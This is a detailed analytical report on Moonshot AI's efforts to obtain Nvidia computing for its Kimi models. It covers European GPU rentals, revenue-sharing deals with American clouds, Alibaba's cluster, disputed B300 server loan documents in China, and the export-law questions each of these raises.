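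In each step of a large training run, the GPUs process a batch of data, combine their results and update the parameters. The next step cannot begin until the slowest GPU has finished. Mixture-of-experts models lengthen the wait because a GPU holding popular experts gets more work than the others. Moonshot addressed this with software that temporarily copies overloaded experts onto less busy GPUs, so that each GPU handles the same amount of work in every step. All 8,000 GPUs still need a fast network between them, and one bad connection can hold up the entire run.

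Copies of a model that are only answering users don't have to communicate with each other, so they can be in different buildings or countries. The fast links matter within each copy. If one server in 1,000 fails, the provider loses a thousandth of its capacity.

The distance to users doesn't matter much either. Beijing is about 7,800 kilometers from Frankfurt, and light in optical fiber needs about 80 milliseconds for the round trip. Real routes are longer, but even a 200-millisecond round trip would add about 2% to the nearly nine seconds needed to generate a 444-token reply at 50 tokens per second. Splitting one copy of K3 between the two cities would be impractical, however, because with one 80-millisecond round trip for each of its 92 layers of routed experts, the model would need more than seven seconds to produce a single token.

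Caching limits how freely Moonshot could move users between sites. In an example from the technical report, a coding request arrives with 400,000 tokens from earlier turns and only 4,000 new ones. A cluster that has cached the earlier tokens processes only the new ones, while any other cluster has to process all 404,000, about 100 times as many. Moonshot therefore sends each session back to the cluster that holds its cache. A European site could handle its own share of sessions, but sending it sudden overflow from China would take a lot of extra computation.

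Training and inference also suit different contracts. A training run needs a fixed block of GPUs for weeks or months without interruption, and the developer may have nothing ready to run on them afterward. Inference needs capacity for as long as the product sells, and demand peaks daily, so a company can rent the capacity it always needs on a long contract and add short rentals for the peaks. Providers offer B200s on the spot market and on one-year and two-year contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026). But short rentals depend on providers having spare GPUs, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity for every type of GPU was sold out in the spring.

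A cluster built for training can easily serve users between runs, since it has more networking than inference requires. Using an inference cluster for training is harder, but reinforcement learning makes it partly possible. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, which is inference. A grader then scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3 this way, for three kinds of work at three levels of effort, and then taught a single final model from all nine. That last step also relied on text the model had generated itself.

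codepointer gives an idea of the proportions. During K3's training, each attempt ran its commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and waiting for the model to generate text could take up about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime. This is a share of the sandbox's time and not of all the computing, because updating the parameters happens elsewhere. It does show that running commands took little time compared with inference. Moonshot also kept each reinforcement learning experiment with very long inputs within a few hundred GPUs, so a cluster of 8,000 could host many of them side by side.

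Moonshot could even generate the attempts in Europe and update the parameters in China. After each update, it would have to send the new 1.56-terabyte version to Europe, which would take about two minutes on a 100-gigabit line. But updating a model of K3's size is demanding. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) wrote in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that training all of its parameters put extraordinary stress on their computing, communication and storage systems, parts of which they had to redesign.

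Software for K3 is available for both inference and training. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced one program for running the model and another for reinforcement learning. CNBC reported that Moonshot wanted the European GPUs mainly for inference, but that plan would not prevent the company from also using them for training. The type of network Moonshot requested would be a better clue to its intentions. A request for 8,000 GPUs on one fast network would suggest that it had training in mind, because inference could run on separate groups of 64.

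### Kimi K4

Moonshot's largest known training plan is for Kimi K4. The Information reported in July that the company needed more Nvidia chips for K4, and two July 29 articles repeated the report without independently confirming it. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, described K4 as significantly larger than K3. Rahmoune (2026), in *IA : malgré Trump, Moonshot veut s'offrir les meilleurs GPU NVIDIA*, also linked the search for chips to K4's training.

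"Significantly larger" is vague, but suppose that K4 has twice as many parameters as K3, both total and active, and trains on twice as many tokens. If K3 trained on 30 trillion tokens, K4 would need about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, four times as many as K3. That would take 138 days on 8,000 Blackwell GPUs at 35% of peak speed, or 55 days on 20,000 equally fast chips, the number reported for a cluster at Alibaba. The European cluster could train such a model, but slowly enough that Moonshot would have good reason to prefer a larger cluster.

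K4 would also raise the demand for inference. In the same number format, a model with twice K3's parameters would take up about 3.1 terabytes, more than the 2.3 terabytes of memory in an eight-GPU B300 server. Each copy would need at least 16 B300s, so 8,000 B300s would hold 500 copies instead of 1,000.

Design changes could offset part of this. In August, Chen and colleagues guessed that K4 would replace the type of attention used in about a quarter of K3's layers, because that type is inefficient in long coding sessions. K3.1 Pro moved to sparse attention two months later, so Moonshot began making long sessions more efficient before K4.

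## Hosting Kimi outside China: European providers and American clouds

Moonshot can serve Kimi to customers abroad by renting GPUs and running the model itself, as it reportedly hoped to do in Europe, or by letting another company run the model and collecting a share of the revenue. The second approach was further along when CNBC's story came out. Amazon and Microsoft both offered Kimi models on their clouds by then, and Chinese media had reported that Amazon was sharing revenue with Moonshot.

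### Who has enough chips in Europe

McHugh (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% in the United States. Several European projects are large enough for a cluster of 8,000 Blackwell GPUs, but other customers had already claimed much of that capacity.

The table lists some of the largest. Nscale, a British neocloud, announced the first two in October 2025. The French AI developer Mistral and the telecom company Deutsche Telekom announced theirs in June 2025. The last entry comes from The Next Web's *A crypto miner became Europe’s most valuable AI startup in two years*. These are announced totals, so fewer GPUs may have been working by November 2026. Nothing links any of these companies to Moonshot's inquiry.

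| Project | GPUs announced | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale, Sines, Portugal (first phase) | 12,600 GB300s | Microsoft |
| Nscale and Aker, Narvik, Norway | About 52,000 GB300s | Microsoft |
| Mistral, near Paris | 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips | Mistral and its cloud customers |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | Up to 10,000 Blackwell GPUs of several kinds | Industrial companies |
| Nscale, Sines (expansion) | More than 66,000 Rubin GPUs, from late 2027 | Microsoft |

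Microsoft accounts for about 130,000 of these GPUs, and The Information names OpenAI as another Nscale customer. The largest order in the table would not have helped Moonshot anyway, because its Rubin chips will start arriving a year after the reported talks.

Five large organizations, including the chip equipment maker ASML and the shipping company CMA CGM, have bought multi-year units of computing capacity that Mistral has yet to build, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). A gigawatt would power about 57 clusters of 8,000 Blackwell GPUs, at the 17.5 megawatts per cluster estimated earlier. Mistral would also be an odd provider for Moonshot, because the two companies sell competing models.

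Smaller neoclouds might want Moonshot's business more, but they would struggle to pay for the hardware. Verda, a European GPU cloud, raised $117 million to expand. At the server prices given earlier, that would buy 1,700 to 2,100 GPUs if Verda spent all of it on hardware. It could borrow to buy more, but lenders would want to know who had promised to rent the GPUs and whether that customer could pay for several years.

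The Next Web describes neoclouds as depending on long contracts with creditworthy customers. This puts Moonshot at a disadvantage, because a startup that may end up on a US blacklist is a much riskier tenant than Microsoft. Moonshot could offer higher rent or pay much of it in advance, but either would use up money it also needs for training.

Power is another limit. Nscale's project with BT and Nvidia in Britain provides 14 megawatts, which would run about 6,400 Blackwell GPUs if the figure includes cooling. Denmark's grid operator stopped accepting new connections after demand overwhelmed the system. OpenAI paused its British data center project in April, citing electricity prices four times those in the United States. A provider that already had chips and a grid connection could choose among customers.

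Nvidia's wishes would also matter. The company put £500 million into Nscale, and Nvidia's chief executive said in October that it had invested $10 billion in European startups and partners in the past year, McHugh reported. Nvidia therefore both allocates scarce chips to many European neoclouds and owns shares in them. Its reported quota on rentals to Chinese customers would strongly influence them, whatever the law allowed.

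### ByteDance as a precedent

Moonshot would not have been the first Chinese company to look for Nvidia chips in Europe. Press reports have described talks between ByteDance and Nscale, a large European neocloud. If those reports are right, Nscale was at least willing to discuss taking on a Chinese customer, but as in Moonshot's case, reported talks do not establish that a deal was made.

ByteDance's access to B200s in Norway is a firmer precedent, since a company filing documents it. But Moonshot reportedly wanted about four times as many GPUs, and ByteDance is far richer, so a provider could more easily trust it to pay.

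### Export law in the EU and Britain

European export law probably did not prevent such a rental. The EU Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under Article 2, a company exports when it sends goods out of the EU, or when it transmits software or technology outside the EU or makes them available electronically to someone there.

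A provider that rents out GPUs in Frankfurt does none of these things. The servers stay in Germany, the customer supplies its own model, and only the output of the customer's own programs goes back to China. BIS reasoned similarly in 2009. As under the BIS opinion, a provider that also gave Moonshot controlled software or technical information would be exporting it.

The regulation's rules on technical assistance are less clear. Article 2's definition includes "any other technical service", so a national authority might argue that it covers computing. But Article 8 requires a license only for assistance related to listed items, and only when the authority has told the provider that those items may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. A provider that already knows of such a purpose must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a license. Running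 a commercial chatbot would not normally involve such a purpose.

Even the military part may not apply to China. It applies only if the destination is under an arms embargo, which the regulation defines as one imposed by a decision or common position of the EU Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The EU's arms embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration by its heads of government, and it is doubtful whether that meets the definition.

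Britain is stricter on this point. In 2022 its government added China to its military end-use control, which lets it require a license for otherwise uncontrolled items going to China's armed forces, police or intelligence services. Great Britain kept an older EU regulation with a similar definition of an export, while Northern Ireland still follows the current EU one. The military end-use control also applies to items that leave the country, so an ordinary rental of servers in London would probably fall outside it.

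The EU's October 2025 sanctions on Russia banned companies from providing certain AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. The EU could presumably write a similar rule for China, but it would need the political will. The summaries of CNBC's story include no reaction to Moonshot's approach from the European Commission or any national government. European providers also had duties under US law because their chips were American.

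### What K3's license allows without a deal

Other companies can run K3 without renting anything to Moonshot. Moonshot AI's license for the published parameters lets anyone download, modify and sell the model for free, except companies in the business it calls "Model as a Service". The term covers giving others access to a model, for example through a programming interface, in a way that lets them meaningfully control its inputs, settings or training data.

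A company in that business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The threshold applies to all their revenue, not only what they earn from K3. The blog Interconnected called it "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

| Use of K3 | Agreement with Moonshot needed? |
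|---|---|
| A bank runs K3 on its own servers for its staff | No |
| A startup with $5 million in annual revenue sells access to K3 | No |
| A neocloud with $100 million in annual revenue sells access to K3 | Yes |
| A software company with no model-hosting business builds K3 into a coding product | No |
| A website passes its users' requests to a company that hosts K3 | No, though the host may need one |
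| A large cloud company that also sells access to models builds K3 into its own product | Yes |

The last row follows from the clause's wording. A company that is above the limit and sells access to models needs an agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose", except internal use. Microsoft therefore could not avoid the requirement by offering K3 only inside an office program.

A separate rule requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither requirement applies to anyone who uses the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

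The naming rule is older than the payment rule. The July 2025 license for Kimi K2, quoted in Willison (2026), added only the naming rule to a standard open-source license. Interconnected also notes that requiring hosts to make a deal is new. In February, Amazon added the earlier Kimi K2.5 to Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). The older terms did not require Amazon to share any revenue.

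The K3 license still leaves a large gap in Moonshot's income. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* explains how an organization can run K3 on machines rented from Amazon. If the organization uses the model only internally, it pays Amazon for the GPUs and pays Moonshot nothing.

A European neocloud could use the license too. Instead of leasing 8,000 GPUs to Moonshot, it could run K3 on them, sell access to its own customers and pay Moonshot a share. Moonshot would get European capacity without renting chips, and the provider would not have a Chinese company as a tenant. But the provider would have to find the users itself, a risk Moonshot would bear under a lease.

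### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Reuters reported in late August that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's revenue from K3. Its three sources said the talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal. They also said that some smaller cloud platforms had already signed similar agreements. Microsoft, Amazon and Google declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond.

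One of the sources said the parties had not settled how to split the revenue, who could have which data, or how to audit the number of tokens. The audit matters because the bill depends on how many tokens customers use. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* pointed out that the cloud company would both count the tokens and owe the money.

A total token count would not be enough for such an audit, because K3's prices differ by type of token. The median coding turn in the benchmark discussed earlier has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, the turn costs about 8.8 cents at Moonshot's prices. If the host recorded all of the input as cached, the turn would cost 4.9 cents with the same number of tokens. Moonshot would need detailed billing records, or an auditor both sides trusted, to spot the difference.

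Moonshot already had a relationship with Amazon before these talks. In July, IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026) described Moonshot using Amazon's data centers in several regions to expand its global service. The article reads like a company announcement and doesn't mention which chips Moonshot used, so it isn't evidence that Amazon was renting Blackwells to Moonshot. It suggests that Moonshot was a customer of the American clouds as well as a supplier to them.

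Microsoft's customers could also use K3 before Reuters reported the talks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) appeared on July 30. Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, and Fireworks is an American company that runs models for others.

The Amazon talks seem to have succeeded within a month. On September 21, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that K3 was available on Bedrock and that the rumored revenue sharing had taken effect (吕, 2026, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*). Clouds would pay Moonshot according to how much their customers used the model. Alibaba's cloud had a similar arrangement, and Moonshot was still working on deals with several other foreign clouds.

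K3's presence on Bedrock is easy to check, but the payment terms are less certain. Yicai did not name its source for them or give a percentage, so it is unclear whether Moonshot got the 30% it had asked for. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* described the arrangement as the first in which a Chinese company supplied a model to the world's three largest clouds for a share of revenue, but Amazon was the only one of the three it named. The license makes some agreement with Amazon likely anyway, because Amazon is far above the $20 million limit.

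Microsoft (2026) went further on November 5, the same day that Tom's Hardware relayed the news about Europe, by announcing that it was offering K3.1 Pro directly on Foundry. In a second post five days later, Microsoft (2026) added a version for which Fireworks supplies the computing and Microsoft handles deployment and governance. The first post lists prices but not what Moonshot earns. There is no comparable report of a deal with Google.

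### Control and customers' data

If Moonshot rents the GPUs, it decides which version of Kimi to run, what to charge and when to release an update, but if a cloud company hosts the model, that company makes many of those decisions. Amazon automatically applies its own safety filters to Kimi models on Bedrock, according to IT168. Moonshot also has to compete with its hosts. Microsoft charges $11.50 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, while Moonshot charged $15 for K3.

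Many business customers would prefer an American host because of their data. A cloud provider that runs the published parameters on its own machines doesn't technically need to send prompts to Moonshot, and could report only token counts if the contract allows it. Reuters' source listed data access among the unresolved issues, so Moonshot may have asked for more than token counts. The Next Web expected data access to be the term most likely to decide the talks.

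If Moonshot rented a European cluster, it would run the service and could see users' prompts. EU data protection law covers remote access from abroad even when the servers are in Europe. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million after finding that it let staff in China access European users' data without showing that the data was protected to EU standards. Moonshot could face the same objection if engineers in Beijing could read European users' prompts.

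### Income

If Moonshot rents the GPUs, it keeps all of the revenue but pays the full rent. By the earlier estimates, 8,000 B300s running coding work at full capacity would bring in $740 million to $940 million a year and cost $760 million a year at November market prices. If a cloud company served the same customers at the same prices and gave Moonshot 30% of the revenue, Moonshot would receive $222 million to $282 million a year and pay no rent.

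Renting is therefore better only if the rent is less than 70% of the revenue. For a full cluster, that limit is $7.40 to $9.40 per GPU-hour. If the cluster were half full, the limit would fall to between $3.70 and $4.70, because Moonshot would owe the same rent for half the traffic. All these limits are below the November market price of a B300, so Moonshot would have needed a discount even for a full cluster.

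Assuming that the customers would be the same favors renting. Reuters described large clouds as the main way for companies like Moonshot to reach businesses, so Amazon and Microsoft could probably sell to many businesses that would never sign up with Moonshot directly. But some customers would switch from Moonshot's own service to a cloud, and Moonshot would earn less from each of them. Moonshot might also have accepted much less than 30%.

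### Legal risk

Hosting by an American cloud avoids most chip export problems because the cloud company runs the model on its own hardware, and Moonshot is not a customer for the chips. But a hosting contract carries a different risk, since the US government could prohibit it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist.

Interconnected explains why this matters more for K3 than for earlier Kimi models. It is uncertain whether courts would let the government stop an American company from downloading a free model. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that such a download might count as exempt "information". Once a company needs a contract with Moonshot, there is clearly a transaction, and the Commerce Department could more easily apply its rules for blocking technology transactions with companies from "foreign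 adversary" countries.

The type of blacklist would also matter. The Entity List restricts the supply of American goods, software and technology to a company, so it would not in itself stop Amazon from hosting K3 or paying Moonshot. Financial sanctions that forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot would end the revenue sharing. They could also deter a European provider, because its banks and suppliers would not want to risk breaking US sanctions.

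If a European provider ended Moonshot's GPU lease, Moonshot's service on those GPUs would stop. If Amazon ended its contract, Moonshot would lose the income and Bedrock would presumably drop the model, but organizations that had downloaded K3 could keep running it themselves.

### Usefulness for training

An American cloud that hosts Kimi pays Moonshot but doesn't give it GPUs. Moonshot could switch a rented cluster from serving customers to reinforcement learning at night, but it can't do that with Bedrock's machines. It may also lose training data. Coding sessions on Moonshot's own service show where the model fails, and the company could use them for training if its users and the law allow it. It wouldn't have access to sessions on a host that keeps prompts private.

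This is one reason deals with American clouds would not have ended Moonshot's search for chips. The clouds could take over serving some of its paying users, freeing its existing GPUs for other work, but Moonshot would still have to rent or buy a large cluster to train K4.

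## Nvidia computing from Chinese suppliers: Alibaba's cluster and the disputed B300 servers

Moonshot reportedly already had access to more Nvidia chips through a Chinese company than it was seeking in Europe. At the end of July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was supplying it with a cluster of about 20,000 chips, which Alibaba did not deny. In November, Bloomberg described documents about a far smaller deal, for 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes those documents.

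### Which chips Alibaba supplied

According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Alibaba's cluster, which made up a substantial part of Moonshot's total computing capacity. Several sources said the agreement was for H200s. Alibaba denied providing H200s and declined to say which chips it did provide.

The type of chip matters because an H20 has only about 15% of an H200's 16-bit speed. If K3 trained on 30 trillion tokens and the chips achieved 35% of their peak speed, as in the earlier estimates, 20,000 H200s could have finished the main training run in about 31 days, while 20,000 H20s would have needed about seven months. So if this cluster trained K3, its chips were probably much closer in speed to an H200 than to an H20. A source could easily confuse the two names, which differ by one zero.

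The H800 would fit both the training claim and Alibaba's denial. Nvidia made it for the Chinese market and could sell it there without a license until late 2023. It has the same 16-bit speed as the H200 but less memory and slower links between chips. The H800 is only a guess, since none of the coverage mentions it.

Other accounts of K3's training involve Blackwell chips. The White House's Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had GB300s and had likely trained its models on them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The Alibaba and Blackwell accounts could both be true, since K3's training had several stages. Moonshot could have used Alibaba's cluster for the main run and Blackwells for reinforcement learning.

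Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest investors and expects the companies it backs to use its cloud, so some of the money it invests comes back as fees. Its Qwen models also compete with Moonshot's. The Next Web relayed a report that some people at Alibaba were disappointed that K3 had beaten Qwen, although both teams had similar resources. When chips are scarce, Alibaba has to choose between its own researchers and a rival it partly owns. A lease in Europe would have made Moonshot less dependent on that choice.

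### Whether the Alibaba arrangement was lawful

Under BIS's long-standing view of cloud computing, Alibaba did not need a license to rent computing time to Moonshot. The legal question is whether Alibaba got the chips lawfully, which depends on their type and location. It is unclear where they were. The table gives the main possibilities under the US rules before November 2026.

| If the chips were | Did somebody need a US license to supply them? |
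|---|---|
| H800s in China, delivered before the rules of late 2023 | No |
| H20s in China, delivered before April 2025 | No |
| H200s in China | Yes, with a presumption of denial until January 2026 and case-by-case review afterward |
| H200s abroad that Alibaba owned | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| H200s abroad that a foreign company owned and rented to Alibaba | No license that BIS was enforcing |

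The last possibility is realistic, since Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips from foreign owners overseas and then leased the capacity to customers in China, according to The Next Web. If Alibaba did this, the arrangement was like the one Moonshot later sought in Europe, but with one more company in between.

Bloomberg's report therefore doesn't establish a violation, even if its sources were right about the H200s. To establish one, the sources would have had to say where the chips were, who owned them and when the owner received them.

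### The B300 documents

The November report is based on two financing contracts signed on August 4. The Thai newspaper article *กำแพงชิปสหรัฐ ‘มีรอยรั่ว’* (bangkokbiznews, 2026) names the parties as Lingmeixin (Beijing) Technology, which owned the servers, and Beijing Zhongguancun Bank, which helped pay for them. The documents were on file with a regulator in Beijing and appeared in an official database.

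Stan reports that Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from a bank, offering as security the servers and its contract to rent them to Moonshot. If Lingmeixin stopped repaying the loan, the bank could claim the servers and presumably the rent. The use of the rental contract as security explains why a loan between two other companies would mention Moonshot.

Lenders register such claims so that a borrower can't secretly pledge the same equipment twice. Neither article names the registry or the filer. Loans against equipment are usually registered in the Chinese central bank's registry. The lender normally makes the filing, and the registry does not check whether it is true.

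According to the documents, the 32 servers were Super Micro machines in Qingyang, a national computing hub in western China. Lingmeixin's website describes the company as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, including the spirit Maotai, and had recently moved into AI. The documents don't show where the drinks company got them, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export license.

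Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers and that it did not give them support or replacement products. Super Micro said it did no business with them and followed US export rules. Both statements could be true even if the documents are accurate, because the servers could have passed through several other owners before reaching China.

### What the 432 million yuan paid for

The two accounts disagree about what the 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) figure refers to. Stan describes it as the value of the rental, while bangkokbiznews treats it as the value of the servers, at 13.5 million yuan each.

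The second reading fits the other numbers better. Bloomberg estimated that the price was about 350% above the US rate, or 4.5 times as high. Dividing $64.8 million by 32 servers and then by 4.5 gives $450,000, which is about what an eight-GPU Blackwell server costs to buy in the United States.

On August 3, one day before the contracts, the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reported in *B300半年涨三倍* that quotes for a B300 server had risen from a little over 4 million yuan around the Lunar New Year to more than 12 million. Sellers who used to change their prices weekly were now changing them daily. At 13.5 million yuan, Lingmeixin's servers would have been expensive, but not far above those quotes.

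If the 432 million yuan was rent after all, the hourly price would depend on the length of the lease. Spread over 256 GPUs, the total comes to about $29 per GPU-hour for one year or $9.60 for three. The three-year figure is slightly below the November market price for a B300, so the description of the price as 350% too high would not fit a three-year lease.

The value in a loan filing may also differ from what anyone paid. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) cautions that values in similar filings describe the property covered by the financing and don't necessarily represent new spending. A high valuation also benefits the borrower by making the loan look safer. Here the loan was only 46% of the stated value.

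### Moonshot's reply

Moonshot said that the documents were inaccurate, that it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin, and that it had neither taken part in nor approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment on November 3, Moonshot's name disappeared from the database records.

The disappearance is suspicious but consistent with either side's account. A lender would correct the filing after a complaint if it had named the wrong customer, but it might also make the same change if the filing was accurate but embarrassing. It would help to know who requested the edit and what reason they gave.

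The two contracts that Bloomberg described were between Lingmeixin and the bank, and Moonshot was not a party to them. They are good evidence that Lingmeixin told the bank Moonshot was a customer, but weaker evidence that Moonshot was one. Lingmeixin, a drone distributor, had a motive to exaggerate, because having a famous AI developer as a tenant would make it much easier to borrow $30 million. But a careful bank would check a contract it was accepting as security, and would probably ask the tenant to confirm it.

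Moonshot might also have rented the machines through an intermediary. It could then truthfully deny any relationship with Lingmeixin while using that company's servers. The reply, as the two articles report it, doesn't address this possibility or whether Moonshot uses B300s in China from any other supplier.

Fraud is also possible. Leiphone's sources knew of at least three or four deals in which a seller falsely claimed to have B300s in stock. These sellers asked for proof of funds and company papers, apparently to collect information on important Chinese companies' finances and purchasing plans. Nothing links Lingmeixin to such a scheme, but in this market a document that mentions a buyer and servers does not prove that either was real.

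Moonshot had strong reasons to deny the story even if it was true. It was planning to list in Hong Kong early the next year, and American officials were already threatening to blacklist it. Its denial is therefore weaker evidence than one from a company without those reasons, though it was specific enough to be disproved. A rental agreement bearing Moonshot's seal, bank transfers or access logs from Qingyang would settle the matter.

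Even if the documents are entirely accurate, they can't show that Moonshot trained K3 on these machines, because the company released the model in July, before the contracts.

### Other chips in Chinese loan records

Loan records have exposed restricted hardware in China several times. Sharetronic, a data center supplier in Shenzhen, offered AI servers as collateral and gave a credit agency redacted invoices, according to Tom's Hardware. Most described the servers in general terms, but Bloomberg found two from May and June 2025 that were more specific. Parameter, a news site, put the total at 276 Super Micro servers with H100 and H200 chips, worth $92 million. Super Micro and Dell both denied selling to Sharetronic.

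Reuters found less conclusive records on companies linked to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The Korea Times published the story as *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). One filing listed 128 servers with eight GPUs each and a computing power of "989 PFLOPs". That is about 966 trillion operations per second per GPU, close to the official 16-bit speed of an H100 or H200. But the H800, which Nvidia was once allowed to sell in China, has the same speed, so Reuters wrote that the records did not establish that the servers contained banned chips, or when and how they had arrived.

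The filing about Moonshot is better on this point because it names the B300, which has never been legal to export to China without a license. A closer parallel appeared on November 27. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a company called Shuoyao had used a GB300 rack in Shanghai to secure a loan. Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Such cases make it more believable that Lingmeixin had B300s, but they don't show who rented them.

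### How much 256 GPUs would add

With eight GPUs each, the 32 servers would hold 256 B300s, 1.3% as many chips as Alibaba's cluster. A B300 is faster than a Hopper chip, so the gap in computing power is smaller. At 16-bit precision, 256 B300s have about the same peak speed as 580 H200s, which would be 3% of the cluster if Alibaba's chips were H200s.

| | Lingmeixin's servers | Alibaba's cluster | Reported European request |
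|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 256 B300s | About 20,000, probably Hopper | At least 8,000 Blackwells |
| Copies of K3 they could hold | 32 | 625, if they were H200s | 500 to 1,000 |
| Evidence | Loan documents that Moonshot disputes | Unnamed sources, with a partial denial by Alibaba | CNBC's report of talks |

With 256 B300s, Moonshot could handle about 3% of the traffic that 8,000 would allow, or run one of its reinforcement learning experiments, which it keeps within a few hundred GPUs. The chips would be useful, but they would fall far short of the demand that made Moonshot stop taking subscriptions in July. The deal matters mostly because of its possible legal consequences.

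### Who would be liable

If the servers reached China without a license, whoever sent them there broke US export rules, even if the shipment started in a third country. The government can impose a civil fine without showing that the exporter knew about the license requirement. The fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, or about $130 million based on the value in the documents. Criminal charges require a willful violation and carry up to 20 years in prison.

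Companies other than the exporter can also be liable, because US rules forbid anyone to buy, sell, finance, store or use an item they know was illegally exported. A buyer of Blackwell chips would find it harder to claim ignorance than a buyer of ordinary laptops, since almost everyone in China's AI industry knows that the chips need a license and that BIS hardly ever grants one.

| Company | Reported role | What US authorities would probably have to show |
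|---|---|---|
| The exporter | Sent the servers to China; identity unknown | That it had no license |
| The drinks company | Sold them to Lingmeixin | That the sale itself needed a license, or that the seller knew of the illegal export |
| Lingmeixin | Bought them and rented them out | That it knew of the illegal export |
| The bank | Financed the purchase | That it knew of the illegal export |
| Moonshot | Rented them, which it denies | That it did rent them, that it knew of the illegal export, and that a remote customer "uses" a server |

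Moonshot would have the best defense, because BIS had long held that a cloud customer receives no goods. But in the letters behind this view, BIS considered whether selling computing time is an export, and did not promise that a customer could knowingly run programs on smuggled machines. Moonshot would also have a weaker defense if it had leased and controlled the physical servers itself, since BIS could call that a transfer of the hardware.

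Nvidia and Super Micro would not be liable merely because their products turned up in Qingyang. Prosecutors would need to show that the companies made the illegal shipment or knowingly helped with it. Prosecutors do pursue people in the industry. On the day news of Sharetronic's invoices came out, they charged a Super Micro co-founder with smuggling chips, Parameter reported.

American courts have little power over a drone distributor in Beijing, so a blacklist is the more realistic threat to the Chinese companies. BIS can put a company on the Entity List without a conviction if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. On November 23, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Loan documents that would be too weak as evidence for a criminal trial might be enough for a listing, which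 could hurt Moonshot far more than a fine on a 32-server deal.

### China's import limits

China also keeps Nvidia's chips out. Ferreira wrote in July that Chinese policies blocked imports of Blackwells while the country tried to build an advanced AI chip industry. Each Nvidia server that a Chinese lab buys is a lost sale for Huawei or another domestic company. In 2025, officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20 and told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips.

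The policy sets Moonshot's interests against the government's. If labs buy slower Chinese chips now, Chinese chipmakers earn money and learn from their customers' problems, and the country may have better chips in a few years. But Moonshot would have to use the slower chips while competing with American companies that can buy whatever Nvidia makes.

Enforcement seems uneven. A Chinese bank was apparently willing to lend against B300 servers and leave a record of it in an official database. Leiphone's sources also described a large company in eastern China trying to buy perhaps more than 10,000 B300 servers and pressing suppliers not to serve a rival. An order that size would cost over 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) at the quoted price, which is a reason for some caution about the rumor. Still, buyers wouldn't bid prices up this far if they expected officials to confiscate the servers.

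### Domestic chips

Chinese chips are available in large numbers. In a summer headline, Leiphone called the Sugon 8000 the first domestic cluster with 100,000 chips and reported that it was fully loaded within a week of opening. In early December, the chip designer Moore Threads delivered a cluster with 20,000 of its MTT S5000 chips, according to a headline shown beside ITBear's *马斯克公开寻租现货GB300，Grok推理需求另找外援* (2026). Moonshot reportedly gets the same number of chips from Alibaba.

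Counting chips exaggerates how close these clusters are to Nvidia's. Huawei said in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips, due in 2026, would each perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. A B200 performs about 4.5 quadrillion. Matching the peak speed of 8,000 B200s would take 36,000 of Huawei's chips, along with more networking, electricity and parts that can fail. Leiphone described a Chinese startup that hopes to beat the H100 with an inference chip at the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia began selling the H100.

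Software is another reason to stay with Nvidia. To switch to other chips, Moonshot would have to rewrite and retest the low-level programs that make K3 fast, and check that the model still gives the same results. It would have to do this before it could trust the new chips with a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

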